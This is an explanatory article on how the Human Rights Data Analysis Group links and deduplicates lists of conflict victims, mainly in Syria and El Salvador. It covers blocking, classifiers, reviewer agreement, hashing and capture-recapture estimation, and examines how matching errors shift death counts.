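# How the Human Rights Data Analysis Group merges lists of victims: record linkage, machine learning and matching error

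## Why victim lists must be merged, and the first Syrian counts (to 2014)

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that applies statistics to records of killings, disappearances and other human rights violations. Its work began in 1991, when Patrick Ball started building databases for human rights groups in El Salvador. The group grew inside the American Association for the Advancement of Science from 1994 to 2003, then inside Benetech, a technology nonprofit, and became independent in February 2013. Truth commissions and international criminal tribunals have used its results.

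Much of this work involves merging lists. During a war, several organisations usually record deaths, each through its own contacts, so a famous killing may appear on four lists and a killing in a remote village on one or none. Adding up the lists counts many people more than once. A shared identity number would make the duplicates easy to find, but conflict records seldom carry one. In *Estimating the size of unobserved populations in human rights*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis that draws on HRDAG's data, Mejia (2016) found that over 99% of the records of one large Syrian monitoring group lacked the national number. Analysts therefore have to match records by name, date and place.

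The lists are not random samples either. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle (2019), in *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond*, point to ruined institutions, danger to field workers and suspicion of data collectors in victims' communities. HRDAG's series of explanatory posts, *Multiple Systems Estimation*, uses the term "convenience sample" because an organisation lists the deaths it hears about, and it may hear less often about the deaths of poor or rural people. Merging the lists cannot correct for this, since it yields a documented count, the number of distinct identified victims, which leaves out everyone whom nobody recorded.

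### From raw records to match groups

Record linkage means deciding which records, within one list or across several, refer to the same person. HRDAG first standardises the fields, since one list may code sex as "M" and "F" and another as 1 and 0 with 99 for unknown.

A set of N records contains N × (N − 1) / 2 possible pairs. In HRDAG's *How we make sure that nobody is counted twice*, a 2013 post about victims of the Kosovo conflict, 32,423 records make 525,609,253 pairs, too many for a person or the analyst's computer to compare. Blocking is a first step that takes little computation and picks out the pairs worth comparing, known as candidate pairs. A blocking rule might keep only pairs with the same year of death, or reject pairs of opposite sex whose ages differ by three years or more. If a rule rejects two records of the same person, no later step can match them, and this missed match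 causes one victim to be counted twice.

Software scores each candidate pair of records on how similar their fields are. A common score for names is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one spelling into the other. For dates, it is the gap in days. A person or a trained model then decides whether the pair is a match. A false match joins the records of two different people and removes a victim from the count.

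Analysts must still combine the pairs into match groups, each holding all the records judged to describe one victim. The simplest rule is transitive closure, which puts A, B and C together if A matches B and B matches C. A single false match can therefore join two groups. HRDAG more often uses hierarchical clustering, which starts from separate records and keeps joining the closest groups until those that remain are too far apart. Finally, the analysts merge each group into one record and note which lists its records came from.

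### The second number

Those notes on origin serve another purpose. Multiple systems estimation, also called capture-recapture, estimates the total number of victims, recorded or not, from how much the lists overlap. Suppose that N people died, that one list names n1 of them and another n2, and that m people appear on both. A victim's chance of being on the first list is n1/N, and on the second n2/N. If presence on one list has no bearing on presence on the other, the chance of being on both is the product of the two, and it must equal m/N:

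(n1 / N) × (n2 / N) = m / N, and so N = n1 × n2 / m.

The post on estimation in HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* takes two lists, of 10 and 8 people, that share two victims. The documented count is 16 and the estimated total is 40. If the linkage had found only one of the two shared victims, the count would have been 17 and the estimate 80.

The formula holds under four conditions: the population does not change during measurement, records are matched correctly, every victim has an equal chance of being recorded, and the lists are independent. The first is a safe assumption for past deaths, but the last two usually fail in a war. If a death on one list is more likely to be on the other as well, the two-list estimate is too low, as HRDAG (2015) explains. With three or more lists, statisticians can model unequal chances and dependence between lists, typically through a regression on the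 number of people found in each combination of lists. But by HRDAG's own account, they still need correct matching, however many lists they have.

### Syria in 2013: one expert and a classifier

HRDAG had mostly worked on conflicts that were over, but the UN human rights office asked it to merge lists of victims in Syria while the war went on and monitoring groups were still revising their records. In January 2013, when the team still belonged to Benetech, *Preliminary Statistical Analysis of Documentation of Killings in the Syrian Arab Republic* (Price, Klingner and Ball, 2013) reported 59,648 documented killings. In June, *Updated Statistical Analysis of Documentation of Killings in the Syrian Arab Republic* (Price, Klingner and colleagues, 2013) raised the count to 92,901 for the period from March 2011 to April 2013. The June report used eight databases, seven from Syrian monitors and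 one from the government, with 263,055 usable records between them.

That many records make about 34.6 billion pairs. The June team split the records into four periods and kept a pair if the deaths were in the same governorate (province) within a day of each other, or if they were within a week of each other and the names differed by an Arabic edit distance of at most 2. This left 38.8 million candidate pairs. Software computed eighteen similarity scores for each pair, including a phonetic comparison for names written in Arabic on one list and in Latin letters on another.

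One Syrian expert, a native Arabic speaker, labelled 14,160 pairs as matches or non-matches. The team used his labels to train an alternating decision tree, a classifier that puts each pair through a set of yes-or-no tests, adds or subtracts points at each, and uses the total to decide whether the pair matches. The team then used the tree to classify all 38.8 million candidate pairs, about 2,700 for every pair the expert had labelled.

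In each round, the software selected the pairs the current model was least certain about, the expert labelled them, and the team refitted the model. The Kosovo post describes the same software from the reviewer's point of view. The software returned doubtful pairs to the reviewer, along with pairs where the model's classification contradicted an earlier human label. When the software had grouped records of different people as a match, the reviewer split the group and added the separated pairs to the training set as non-matches.

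The Syrian model classified 86% of the training pairs correctly. In cross-validation, the team fitted the model on nine tenths of the labelled pairs and tested it on the remaining tenth. Its agreement with the expert beyond chance (the kappa statistic, worked through below) ranged from 0.77 to 0.81 across the four periods. It is hard to derive an error rate for the count from these figures. The labelled pairs were deliberately difficult, so accuracy over all candidate pairs was probably higher. But the June report gives neither precision (the share of declared matches that are right) nor recall (the share of true matches that the process finds), and a test on labelled pairs cannot detect true matches that blocking had already discarded. The clustering joined two groups only if even their least similar records were close enough, and the team set that cut-off by hand.

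### Syria in 2014: five reviewers

For the third report, in August 2014, HRDAG changed both the sources and the method. *Updated Statistical Analysis of Documentation of Killings in the Syrian Arab Republic* (Price, Gohdes and Ball, 2014) merged five lists. The Syrian Network for Human Rights and the Violations Documentation Centre supplied lists that ran to April 2014, as did the Syrian Center for Statistics and Research. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights had declined to share an update, so its list stopped at April 2013, and the Syrian government's stopped at March 2012.

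| Report | Lists | Usable records | Excluded records | Final match decisions | Documented count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | 7 | 147,349 | 17,926 | Classifier trained on 8,280 labelled pairs | 59,648 |
| June 2013 | 8 | 263,055 | 37,988 | Classifier trained on 14,160 labelled pairs | 92,901 |
| August 2014 | 5 | 318,910 | 51,953 | Five human reviewers | 191,369 |

The excluded records lacked a name, a date or a place of death. In 2014 they made up 14% of the records HRDAG received. HRDAG left them out because adding them would have risked double counting. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* gives the example of one report that mentions five unnamed victims and another that mentions seven. Nobody can tell whether the five are among the seven, the two groups partly overlap, or the reports concern different events. Some of the 51,953 excluded records must describe people who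 appear nowhere else, and some probably describe people already in the count.

An automated pass over the 318,910 usable records produced blocks of records that shared a name, a date, a place or some combination of these. Three native Arabic speakers then reviewed the records in the original text, and two other reviewers used machine translations into English, sometimes working pair by pair and sometimes in whole spreadsheets. They applied the transitive rule, so if record A matched B and B matched C, all three belonged to the same group. They merged each group into a single record. Where fields disagreed, the merged record took the most frequent value, with ties broken at random. For example, if two records gave the victim's age as 19 and a third gave 20, the merged record listed 19.

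The merged records then went through another round of matching. Two records with the same name, place and date might be merged, and the merged record might then match a third dated a week later. Later rounds also compared records that the first had kept apart, such as a death entered under 31 December 2011 on one list and 1 January 2012 on another, or under neighbouring governorates.

### What the reviewers' agreement measures

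The reviewers' assignments overlapped, so HRDAG could check their judgments against each other. In the report's worked example, two reviewers, one reading English and one Arabic, judged the same 4,084 pairs. Both called 2,593 pairs matches and 1,481 non-matches, and they disagreed on the other 10, an agreement rate of 99.8%.

Two people guessing would also agree some of the time, and kappa corrects for this:

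κ = (pa − pc) / (1 − pc),

where pa is the observed agreement and pc the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each reviewer says "match". One reviewer declared 2,600 matches and the other 2,596, so pc = (2,600/4,084) × (2,596/4,084) + (1,484/4,084) × (1,488/4,084), or about 0.54. Price and colleagues put kappa at 0.996. The unrounded figures give 0.995, a difference of no consequence. Across the whole project kappa stayed above 0.9 and raw agreement above 97%.

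So the reviewers were consistent with one another, and reading in translation seems to have done little harm. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Two men with the same common name may die in the same town on the same day, and with age missing from 83.8% of the records, both reviewers may merge their records with equal confidence. Mejia compares a reviewer's verdict to a doctor's diagnosis, which people treat as the standard because nothing better is available, though it can still differ from the truth. Kappa also covers only the pairs that two reviewers examined, so it gives no information about matches that never reached them.

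### By model or by hand

Later papers treat the 2014 figure as the product of manual matching. *Unique Entity Estimation with Application to the Syrian Conflict* (Chen, Shrivastava and Steorts, 2017), which re-estimates the count with hashing techniques, describes five HRDAG experts reviewing pairs by hand. The 2014 report is less clear. Its method section describes human review throughout, but elsewhere the report credits "computer modeling" with catching duplicates and mentions refinements to "the matching model". Mejia, who worked with HRDAG's researchers, clarifies that a classification algorithm made the decisions after blocking in 2013, while people made every final match decision in 2014. The computer's role in 2014 was to sort records into blocks.

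Mejia calls the effort laudable but "not an especially sustainable or replicable one", and HRDAG generally takes a similar view. In its series on estimation, HRDAG argues for machine-assisted matching because human judgements drift over time and nobody can repeat months of reading to test how a slightly looser rule on dates would change the result. HRDAG later used the labels as training data for the classifiers it built for Syria.

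The change of method makes the two totals hard to compare. The count rose by 98,468 between June 2013 and August 2014, but only 61,816 of the killings in the later report date from May 2013 or after. The rest of the increase, about 37,000, comes from the period the earlier report had already covered. HRDAG's *Updated Casualty Count for Syria* (2014) attributes this to old deaths coming to light, and the lists did grow. Mejia found that the Syrian Network for Human Rights' list went from about 51,000 to 75,000 distinct records for the same months.

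New records do not explain everything, though. Mejia compared HRDAG's linked data from 2013 and 2014 for the governorate of Homs, using the three lists that had been updated. In the 2013 version, 798 of the 5,647 victims on the Syrian Center's list appeared on neither of the other two. In the 2014 version, 4,171 of 5,543 did. Mejia suggests that deaths had been dropped from the Center's list, but the linkage is a more likely cause, because 46,897 of the list's 47,102 distinct records nationwide from 2013 were still there a year later. Either the classifier had joined many records that did not belong together, or the reviewers missed many that did. The national figures fit the same pattern, with 55,289 killings in the 2014 count recorded only on the Center's list. If most of the Homs shift came from missed matches, the 2014 count of 191,369 is substantially too high. Mejia proposed linking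 both versions again with a single procedure.

HRDAG's own caveat is milder. Price and colleagues write that the enumeration may slightly overcount identified, reported killings, because some duplicates may remain and some records may be wrong (deaths from illness, people later found alive, or invented names). The monitoring groups had passed on fewer than 1,000 examples of such errors. The list of caveats does not include false matches, which would lower the count.

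HRDAG also presents 191,369 as a minimum for all killings in the period. HRDAG's *Counting Casualties in Syria* (2013) had explained that duplicates and errors inflate the tally of documented deaths, while undocumented deaths are missing from it. The figure is therefore a minimum only if the undocumented deaths outnumber the surplus records. HRDAG had reason to think they did. Of the 189,739 killings on the four monitoring groups' lists, 60% appeared on only one list and just 4,877 on all four. Such thin overlap is a sign of many unrecorded victims, though missed matches would also reduce the overlap. An abstract for a talk by Ball, Gohdes and Price, posted by Carnegie Mellon University (2014), put the preliminary estimate at up to twice the documented toll. HRDAG published no estimate of the total with the August report because the underlying lists were still changing. Ball told FiveThirtyEight,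 in an interview quoted in HRDAG's *Why It Took So Long To Update the U.N.-Sponsored Syria Death Count* (2014), that each new delivery of records was "a lot like redoing the whole project".

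## Searching billions of pairs: Syria from 2015

Records kept arriving after the August 2014 count, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of records. The 354,996 Syrian records that HRDAG shared with academic statisticians make about 63 billion pairs. Chen and colleagues estimated that scoring them all for similarity would take more than eight days on a machine with 28 processor cores. Ball, at HRDAG, had about 360,000 records, which make 65 billion pairs. HRDAG's more detailed comparisons took about eight hours per 100 million pairs, so the full set would have occupied 100 computers for some 50 hours each, which was impractical to repeat for every new delivery of records.

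### Blocking rules learned from labels

Analysts traditionally write blocking rules based on which fields they expect true matches to share. In HRDAG's *A geeky deep-dive*, published in January 2016, Ball introduced a way to choose the rules using labelled pairs instead. This method cut the 65 billion pairs to about 43 million.

Each rule is a set of conditions, such as the same date of death and the same first five letters of the name. A pair becomes a candidate if it satisfies every condition in at least one rule. Ball judges a set of rules by its pairs completeness (the share of known matches it keeps) and its reduction rate (the share of all possible pairs it discards). In his invented example, a rule requiring the same birth year and sex keeps 17 of 120 pairs, a reduction rate of 86%. The same rate would leave more than 9 billion Syrian pairs, so Ball aimed for at least 99.9%.

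HRDAG's reviewers had by then labelled over 215,000 pairs. HRDAG's *How do we find duplicates among multiple, giant datasets?* shows the search at work on 105,248 labelled matches and several thousand possible rules. The program ignores any rule that generates more than 100 million pairs and scores each of the others by its gain:

gain = ½ × [(matches the rule covers / matches still uncovered) + (1 − pairs the rule generates / 100 million)].

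The search picks the rule with the highest gain, removes the matches it covers, and scores the remaining rules again. The first rule covered 95,339 matches and generated only 2 million pairs. The second left 1,969 matches uncovered and brought the total to 17 million pairs. When the search stopped making progress, 394 matches remained uncovered and the total was 48.6 million pairs. This total counts a pair twice if two rules generate it, which probably explains why the figure in the announcement is lower, at 43 million.

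These rules kept 99.6% of the labelled matches, but the program measured this on the same matches it had used to choose the rules. Ball also warns that the result can only be as good as the training data. If reviewers have never labelled a match with swapped first and last names, nothing in the training data would lead the search to pick a rule that catches one.

### Locality sensitive hashing

Rebecca Steorts, a statistician at Duke University, worked with HRDAG on a blocking method that builds its blocks without labels. HRDAG supplied the records and the hand-labelled pairs for testing, and Megan Price, then its director of research, was a co-author of the first Syrian paper. The records came from three of the monitoring groups behind the 2014 count and from Syria Shuhada, a website that gathers reports from other sources.

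A hash function turns a record into a short code. Locality-sensitive hashing is more likely to give the same code to similar records than to dissimilar ones. The software first breaks each record into overlapping strings of a few letters. With two-letter strings, SMITH becomes SM, MI, IT, TH and SMYTH becomes SM, MY, YT, TH. The Jaccard similarity J is the number of strings the two records share divided by the number of distinct strings in either. For these two names, it is 2/6, or one third.

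Next, the software puts all possible strings in a random order. A record's minhash is whichever of its strings comes first in that order. Two records have the same minhash exactly when the first string in their combined set belongs to both, which happens with probability J.

A single minhash would put too many unrelated records together. The software therefore computes K minhashes, each from a fresh random order, and joins them into a key. Records with the same key fall into the same bucket of a table. It builds L such tables and compares any two records that share a bucket in at least one of them. The chance of sharing a bucket in one table is J^K, and the chance of missing each other in all L tables is (1 − J^K)^L. The probability that the software retrieves the pair is therefore

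1 − (1 − J^K)^L.

With K = 15 and L = 10, this probability is about 90% for a pair with J = 0.9, 30% at J = 0.8 and 0.03% at J = 0.5. A larger K makes the buckets more selective, and a larger L gives each pair more chances to share a bucket.

Sadosky, Shrivastava and colleagues (2015), in *Blocking Methods Applied to Casualty Records from the Syrian Conflict*, tested the method on 296,245 records, with K between 15 and 35 and L between 100 and 1,000. The best settings kept about 99% of the labelled matches, discarded about 99% of all pairs and ran in ten minutes. Older methods took hours or days on a sample of 20,000 records. Requiring exact agreement on chosen fields kept at most 30% of the matches, and the best combinations of fields kept about 80%.

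The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of hashing over rule-based blocking. The sample of 20,000 records contained only 75 labelled matches, and Ball's learned rules, which also combine fields, soon reached 99.6% on a much larger set. The poor results therefore reflect the particular rules that Sadosky and colleagues tried more than rule-based blocking in general. Discarding 99% of the pairs would also leave about 440 million, ten times as many as the learned rules left.

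Nearly all the pairs that hashing retrieved were of different people, as one would expect from a blocking step. The larger difficulty was that a record could fall into several blocks, so the team could not link each block separately and add up the results. The Bayesian linkage models that Steorts had in mind for the next step would also have taken 12 to 24 hours for a single block of 500 records, and the paper therefore gives no death count.

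### Estimating the count without linking everyone

In work that appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in a journal in 2018, Chen, Shrivastava and Steorts avoided this problem by estimating how many distinct people the records describe without working out every match group. If each record is a point, and a line joins any two records of the same person, each person is a separate group of points. The number of groups is the documented count.

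The hashing step finds only a share p of the true links. Missing links break some groups apart, so a simple count of the groups comes out too high. If the sampler finds each link independently with probability p, the groups break at known rates:

| True group | Stays whole | Becomes a pair and a single | Becomes all singles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two records | p | cannot happen | 1 − p |
| Three records | p²(3 − 2p) | 3p(1 − p)² | (1 − p)³ |

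A group of three records has three links, and any two are enough to connect all three. The chance that the group stays connected is therefore p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or p²(3 − 2p).

Let G1, G2 and G3 be the true numbers of singles, pairs and triples, and g1, g2 and g3 the numbers observed. On average,

g3 = p²(3 − 2p) × G3

g2 = p × G2 + 3p(1 − p)² × G3

g1 = G1 + 2(1 − p) × G2 + 3(1 − p)² × G3.

The first equation gives G3, the second then gives G2, and the third gives G1. Chen and colleagues assume that groups of four or more stay whole. This is reasonable when p is high, since at p = 0.83 independent sampling would break up a group of four only about 2% of the time. Adding everything together gives the estimator:

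people = g1 + g2 × (2p − 1)/p + g3 × [1 − 6p(1 − p)²] / [p²(3 − 2p)] + g4 + g5 + …

Suppose p = 0.83 and the sampler shows 800 singles, 100 pairs and 10 triples, or 910 groups. The number of true triples is 10 / 0.923, or about 10.8. The number of true pairs is 100 / 0.83, less a small correction for broken triples, or about 119.5. About 41 of the observed singles come from broken pairs and one comes from a broken triple, which leaves 758.4 true singles. The estimate is therefore 758.4 + 119.5 + 10.8, or about 889 people, from the same 1,030 records.

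For Syria, the team set K = 15 and L = 10, which produced 452,728 pairs in 127 seconds. People could not label that many, so the team used a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary separating two classes by the widest margin. They trained it on pairs that HRDAG's reviewers had labelled. They also used these labels to calculate p, and found that the sampler had picked up 83% of the labelled matches.

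| Work | Records | Pairs kept for comparison | Labelled matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadosky and colleagues | 296,245 | about 440 million, at a 99% reduction | about 99% |
| HRDAG, January 2016 | about 360,000 | about 43 million | 99.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 354,996 | 452,728 | 83% |

Losing 17% of the matches would be a serious problem in ordinary blocking, but the estimator corrects for the loss. In a test on 324,074 North Carolina voter records, known to describe 255,447 people, its error was about 0.3%.

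### How far the estimate supports HRDAG's count

The Syrian estimate was 191,874 ± 1,772 documented deaths up to April 2014. Chen and colleagues stress how close this is to HRDAG's 191,369. Duke Today's *Making Sense of Syria's Murky Death Toll* contrasts the months of human review with a model that took "as little as two minutes". The two minutes cover only the sampling of pairs, and both the classifier and p depended on labels from the human review.

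The two figures also come from different sets of records. HRDAG's 2014 count included the lists of the Syrian government and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights. The later estimate used neither and added Syria Shuhada. Even if both methods were perfect, the totals would agree only if about as many victims appeared solely in Syria Shuhada's records as appeared solely in those of the Observatory or the government.

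Chen and colleagues call the margin of 1,772 a standard deviation, while Duke Today treats it as a 95% range. Their variance formula accounts only for random error from sampling links and assumes that p and all the labels are correct. For these data, it gives a standard deviation of at most about 180, and the paper does not explain why the reported figure is larger.

Errors in p could easily matter more. If all the duplicates came in pairs, a change of one percentage point in p would move the estimate by about 2,000 people; if they all came in triples, by about 700. The 83% figure is right only if the labelled matches resemble the unlabelled ones. If the records in unlabelled matches are less alike, the sampler finds fewer of those matches, and both p and the death count are too high. The formula also treats links as independent, although three records in the same bucket are all compared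 with one another.

The classifier also introduces errors. Chen and colleagues report 99.9% accuracy on test pairs and a precision of up to 0.99. Merging 354,996 records into 191,874 people takes about 163,000 joins. If 1% of those were false, the estimate would be about 1,600 too low. If HRDAG's reviewers had a consistent habit, such as rejecting true matches whose dates were far apart, the classifier would have learned it from their labels. The agreement between the two totals does not rule out such an error.

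### Deaths in custody

HRDAG continued to link records in full. Multiple systems estimation requires knowing which lists name each victim, so an estimate of the number of people is not enough. *Technical Memo for Amnesty International Report on Deaths in Detention* (Price, Gohdes and Ball, 2016) gives the most detailed account of the Syrian method after 2014. The team began with 413,954 records of all kinds of killings from four monitoring groups and picked out the deaths in custody after linkage.

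HRDAG used 33 learned blocking rules to reduce about 85 billion pairs to 44,448,855, missing 0.4% of the labelled matches. Four of the rules used locality sensitive hashing on names. The team then described each pair by 32 comparisons and trained gradient boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it.

On 115,915 labelled pairs held back for testing, the model agreed with the reviewers on 27,510 matches and 80,795 non-matches. It missed 4,521 matches and wrongly declared 3,089 others, giving a precision of 90% and a recall of 86%. These rates do not apply directly to the full set, because the team had chosen hard pairs for the test. Most of the 44 million candidate pairs were easier non-matches, but with so many of them, even a low error rate could produce many false matches. The reviewers were also less consistent than in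 2014, with kappa falling from above 0.9 to between 0.80 and 0.82.

Clustering could undo some of the model's mistakes. The team first joined all records connected by match scores above 0.4, then split these large groups by hierarchical clustering, using the average similarity between clusters.

The result was 12,270 documented deaths in government custody between March 2011 and December 2015. For another 8,658 victims, the records did not show whether they had died in state custody. The team used a statistical model to fill in the missing answers 25 times, a method called imputation, which raised the count to an average of 13,340. Multiple systems estimation then gave a total of 17,723, with a 95% credible interval of 13,409 to 18,713. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the imputation and the estimation, but not for errors in the match groups. In December 2024 HRDAG released another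 report on deaths in custody, produced with the UN human rights office, which covers 2011 to 2023.

Linkage still excluded records without a name, date or place of death. In 2021 HRDAG described an attempt to recover missing governorates by searching other text fields for place names. In a test on records whose governorate was known, the method got 74% right. Phrases such as "Aleppo Homs road" were difficult because they could refer to a place in either governorate or to the highway between them. HRDAG judged that the method needed more work. A wrong governorate can do more harm than a blank one, because the record then enters linkage with an error that makes its true match harder to find.

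### The UN's ten-year count

In September 2021 the UN published its first new total for Syria since 2014. *Oral update on the extent of conflict-related deaths* (Bachelet, 2021), a statement by the UN human rights chief, gave 350,209 identified people killed between March 2011 and March 2021. As in earlier counts, each record needed a full name, date and governorate. On linkage, the statement mentioned only an "exhaustive review" to prevent duplicates.

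A fuller explanation accompanied the estimate of civilian deaths, which UN News (2022) reported in June. The formal document, OHCHR's *Civilian deaths in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2023), confirms that HRDAG merged eight sources using "semi-supervised record linkage", alternating between human review and computer modelling. It refers readers to HRDAG's 2014 report and the 2016 memo for details, and does not give the number of input records, the blocking rules or the error rates for the new work.

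The sources consistently listed 143,350 of the 350,209 people as civilians. HRDAG imputed the status of those whose records were blank or contradictory, then used multiple systems estimation to estimate a total of 306,887 civilian deaths, with a 95% credible interval of 281,443 to 337,971. OHCHR describes the difference of 163,537 as undocumented deaths. That figure is probably too high, because the total also includes documented victims whom HRDAG classed as civilians by imputation, from among the 67,884 whose status was unclear.

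The yearly figures for documented deaths add up to 176,103 by the end of 2014, yet HRDAG had already counted 191,369 by April of that year. The new count used all five of the earlier sources and two more that covered the same years, so it should have been higher. OHCHR does not explain the drop. The monitoring groups may have withdrawn or redated some records, or the newer linkage may have made more false matches. The reviewers may also have missed many matches in 2014, as Mejia's comparison for Homs suggested, which would have made the earlier count too high. In that case, the 2018 estimate of 191,874 was probably too high as well, because it relied on labels from the same review.

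Outside researchers cannot settle the question by linking the records again. Airwars' *Is a final Syrian civilian casualty count possible?* (2025) notes that the UN has not released the full list of names.

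## How matching errors change death estimates, and the Bayesian response

Suppose that one list names 1,000 victims, another names 800, and 400 people appear on both. The documented count is 1,400, and the two-list formula gives an estimated total of 2,000. Matching errors move the two figures by very different amounts:

| Result of linkage | Matches | Documented count | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
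| Correct | 400 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 40 true matches missed | 360 | 1,440 | 2,222 |
| 40 false matches added | 440 | 1,360 | 1,818 |

Missing a tenth of the matches raises the count by 3% and the estimated total by 11%. The count is the combined length of the lists minus the matches, so each missed match adds one person. The estimated total is calculated by dividing by the number of matches, so each missed match adds roughly N/m people, here 2,000/400, or 5. Each missed match adds far more people when the lists overlap less. If they shared only 100 victims, the estimate would be 8,000, and each missed match would add about 80.

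Missed and false matches can also cancel out. If linkage has recall R and precision P, it produces m × R/P matches, and the two-list estimate is N × P/R. With both at 90%, the estimate is right even though one in ten of the matches joins records of two different people. Errors within a list change the estimate less. One duplicate left on the first list adds one person to the count and 800/400 = 2 to the estimated total.

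*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which deals with deaths in Gaza, still lists correct matching as a condition of the two-list formula.

### Three lists, and errors that cluster

With three lists, a missed match can push the total in either direction. Suppose that 10,000 people died and each of three independent lists names one in five of them. On average, 80 people are on all three lists, 320 on each pair of lists only, 1,280 on each list alone and 5,120 on none. One common model allows for dependence between every pair of lists and estimates the last group as

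unrecorded = a × s1 × s2 × s3 / (p12 × p13 × p23),

where a is the number of people on all three lists, s1 the number on list 1 alone, and p12 the number on lists 1 and 2 only. If linkage misses a tenth of the matches among people on exactly two lists, the estimated total rises to about 13,100. If it instead detaches the third list's record from 8 of the 80 people on all three, the total falls to about 9,400, because a shrinks and p12 grows. Sadinle (2018), in *Bayesian Propagation of Record Linkage Uncertainty into Population Size Estimation*, gives the general rule that too few links make the estimate too high and too many make it too low. The rule holds for two lists, but not for every error with three.

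Errors that cluster in one place distort comparisons as well as totals. Suppose the two-list example covers two regions, each with 1,000 deaths. If all 40 missed matches fall in one region, its estimate rises to 1,250 while the other stays at 1,000, so the first region appears to have had 25% more deaths.

Matching errors that cluster by source are harder to notice. If two organisations transliterate Arabic names differently, linkage will miss more matches between their lists than between others. The two lists will then seem to cover different victims, and an analyst could mistake a difference in spelling for a real pattern in reporting. False matches are likely to cluster around shared surnames. *A Unified Framework for De-Duplication and Population Size Estimation* (Tancredi, Steorts and Liseo, 2020) reports that most attacks in the Syrian province of Raqqa killed whole families, leaving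 records that differ only in the first name.

### Treating the grouping as unknown

HRDAG's classifiers lead to a single set of match groups. Bayesian linkage, which came mainly from academic statisticians, treats the grouping of records into people as unknown. It produces a large sample of plausible groupings, in which more probable ones appear more often. Unlike the hashing estimator of Chen and colleagues, it also shows which lists name each person.

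A model that judges each pair of records separately can match A with B and B with C but reject A with C. When Sadinle ran such a model on lists from El Salvador, each draw contained between 84 and 156 of these contradictions. *Detecting duplicates in a homicide registry using a Bayesian partitioning approach* (Sadinle 2014) had avoided them by sampling whole groupings, in which every record belongs to exactly one group. Ten records can be grouped in 115,975 ways and fifteen in more than 1.38 billion, so no computer can list every grouping for a real file. Blocking rules out most of them, and a Gibbs sampler explores the rest. It takes one record out of its group, calculates the probability that the record belongs to each existing group or stands alone, and places it at random according to those probabilities. It does this for each record in turn, and repeats the whole process thousands of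 times. If two records share a group in 70% of the draws, the estimated probability that they match is 70%.

These probabilities require a prior on the groupings and a model of how errors enter the records. In *A Bayesian Approach to Graphical Record Linkage and De-duplication* (2013), which appeared in a journal in 2016, Steorts, Hall and Fienberg treat each record as a distorted copy of a person's true details. A field is correct with probability 1 − α, and otherwise its value is a random draw from the values found in the population. Suppose that a share θ of the population has a certain name. If two records both give that name, the odds that they describe the same person go up by a factor of

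(1 − α)² / θ + 2α − α².

If the names differ, the disagreement multiplies the odds by 2α − α². With α at 5%, agreement on a name shared by one person in 50 multiplies the odds by 45, and agreement on a name shared by one in 5,000 multiplies them by about 4,500. A disagreement divides the odds by about 10, or by 50 if α is 1%. The prior supplies the starting odds. If each record is equally likely to describe any of N people, two records have a 1/N chance of describing the same person.

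None of this requires labelled pairs, which was the attraction for Sadinle. The UN Truth Commission for El Salvador collected testimony in 1992 and 1993 about killings during the civil war of 1980 to 1991. Several relatives or friends might report the same victim, often with conflicting details, so a reliable training set would have been difficult to build. Sadinle models the comparisons between records rather than the records themselves. Each comparison falls into a level of disagreement, from none to extreme, which allows for partial agreement between spellings and for missing fields. The analyst uses the prior to add what they know about the data. In the 2018 study, Sadinle assumed that at least 95% of true matches agree exactly on the given name and at least 70% on the day of death.

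A narrow range of plausible groupings can still be wrong. Steorts, Hall and Fienberg tested their model on three waves of a US survey that covered 34,945 people. The model estimated 35,992 people with a standard error of 19, which was 55 standard errors too high. They attributed the error mostly to people who had moved between states from one wave to the next. The standard error reflects only the uncertainty the model allows for, and an error in the model itself can be far larger.

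### From many groupings to one total

In a 2018 study, Sadinle estimated the number of killings in the department of San Salvador, accounting for uncertainty in linkage. Patrick Ball and Megan Price of HRDAG provided access to the data. One list (1,364 records) came from reports by Tutela Legal, the Catholic archdiocese's human rights project, that the organisation El Rescate had digitised. The others came from the Salvadoran Human Rights Commission (CDHES, 285 records) and the UN Truth Commission (440 records).

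The method, linkage averaging, has two stages. The first draws a sample of groupings. The second counts, for each grouping, how many people appear in each combination of lists, and runs an ordinary multiple systems estimate on those counts. The average of the resulting probability distributions is the final answer:

p(N) ≈ (1/d) × [p(N | grouping 1) + … + p(N | grouping d)].

The variance of N then splits into two parts. One is the variance of the mean estimate across groupings, which comes from linkage. The other is the average variance within a grouping, which would remain even if the linkage were perfect.

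The documented count came to 1,900, with a 99% credible interval of 1,892 to 1,906. The estimated totals were far less certain:

| Lists used | Estimated total | 99% credible interval | Share of variance from linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutela Legal and CDHES | 7,852 | 5,613 to 11,367 | 5.1% |
| Tutela Legal and Truth Commission | 15,082 | 10,156 to 23,218 | 6.7% |
| CDHES and Truth Commission | 5,253 | 3,212 to 9,113 | 2.7% |
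| All three, averaged over seven models of dependence | 13,432 | 5,627 to 25,404 | 12% |
| All three, with hidden groups of victims who differ in their chances of being recorded | 13,924 | 4,922 to 31,429 | 6.3% |

When the seven models were averaged, 77% of the variance came from uncertainty about which lists depend on which. Sadinle gives no intervals with the linkage held fixed, but removing 12% of the variance would reduce the standard deviation by about 6%. Sadinle concludes that ignoring linkage uncertainty would have done little harm here but might do harm elsewhere, and that the only way to find out is to do the full calculation.

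One of Sadinle's illustrations suggests why the effect was small. One list has three men named Pedro Garcia, killed on different dates in 1980, and another has a Pedro Garcia with only the year of death. The sampler may match this record to any of the three, depending on the draw. The linkage is therefore uncertain, but the overlap between the lists is the same each time.

The small effect also depends on Sadinle's decision, before sampling, to rule out every pair whose given names or family names differed strongly. This left 699 candidate pairs out of 2,180,916. A victim who appears under a nickname on one list would therefore count as two people in every draw. The interval of 1,892 to 1,906 would not reflect that error, and these lists have no ground truth to check against.

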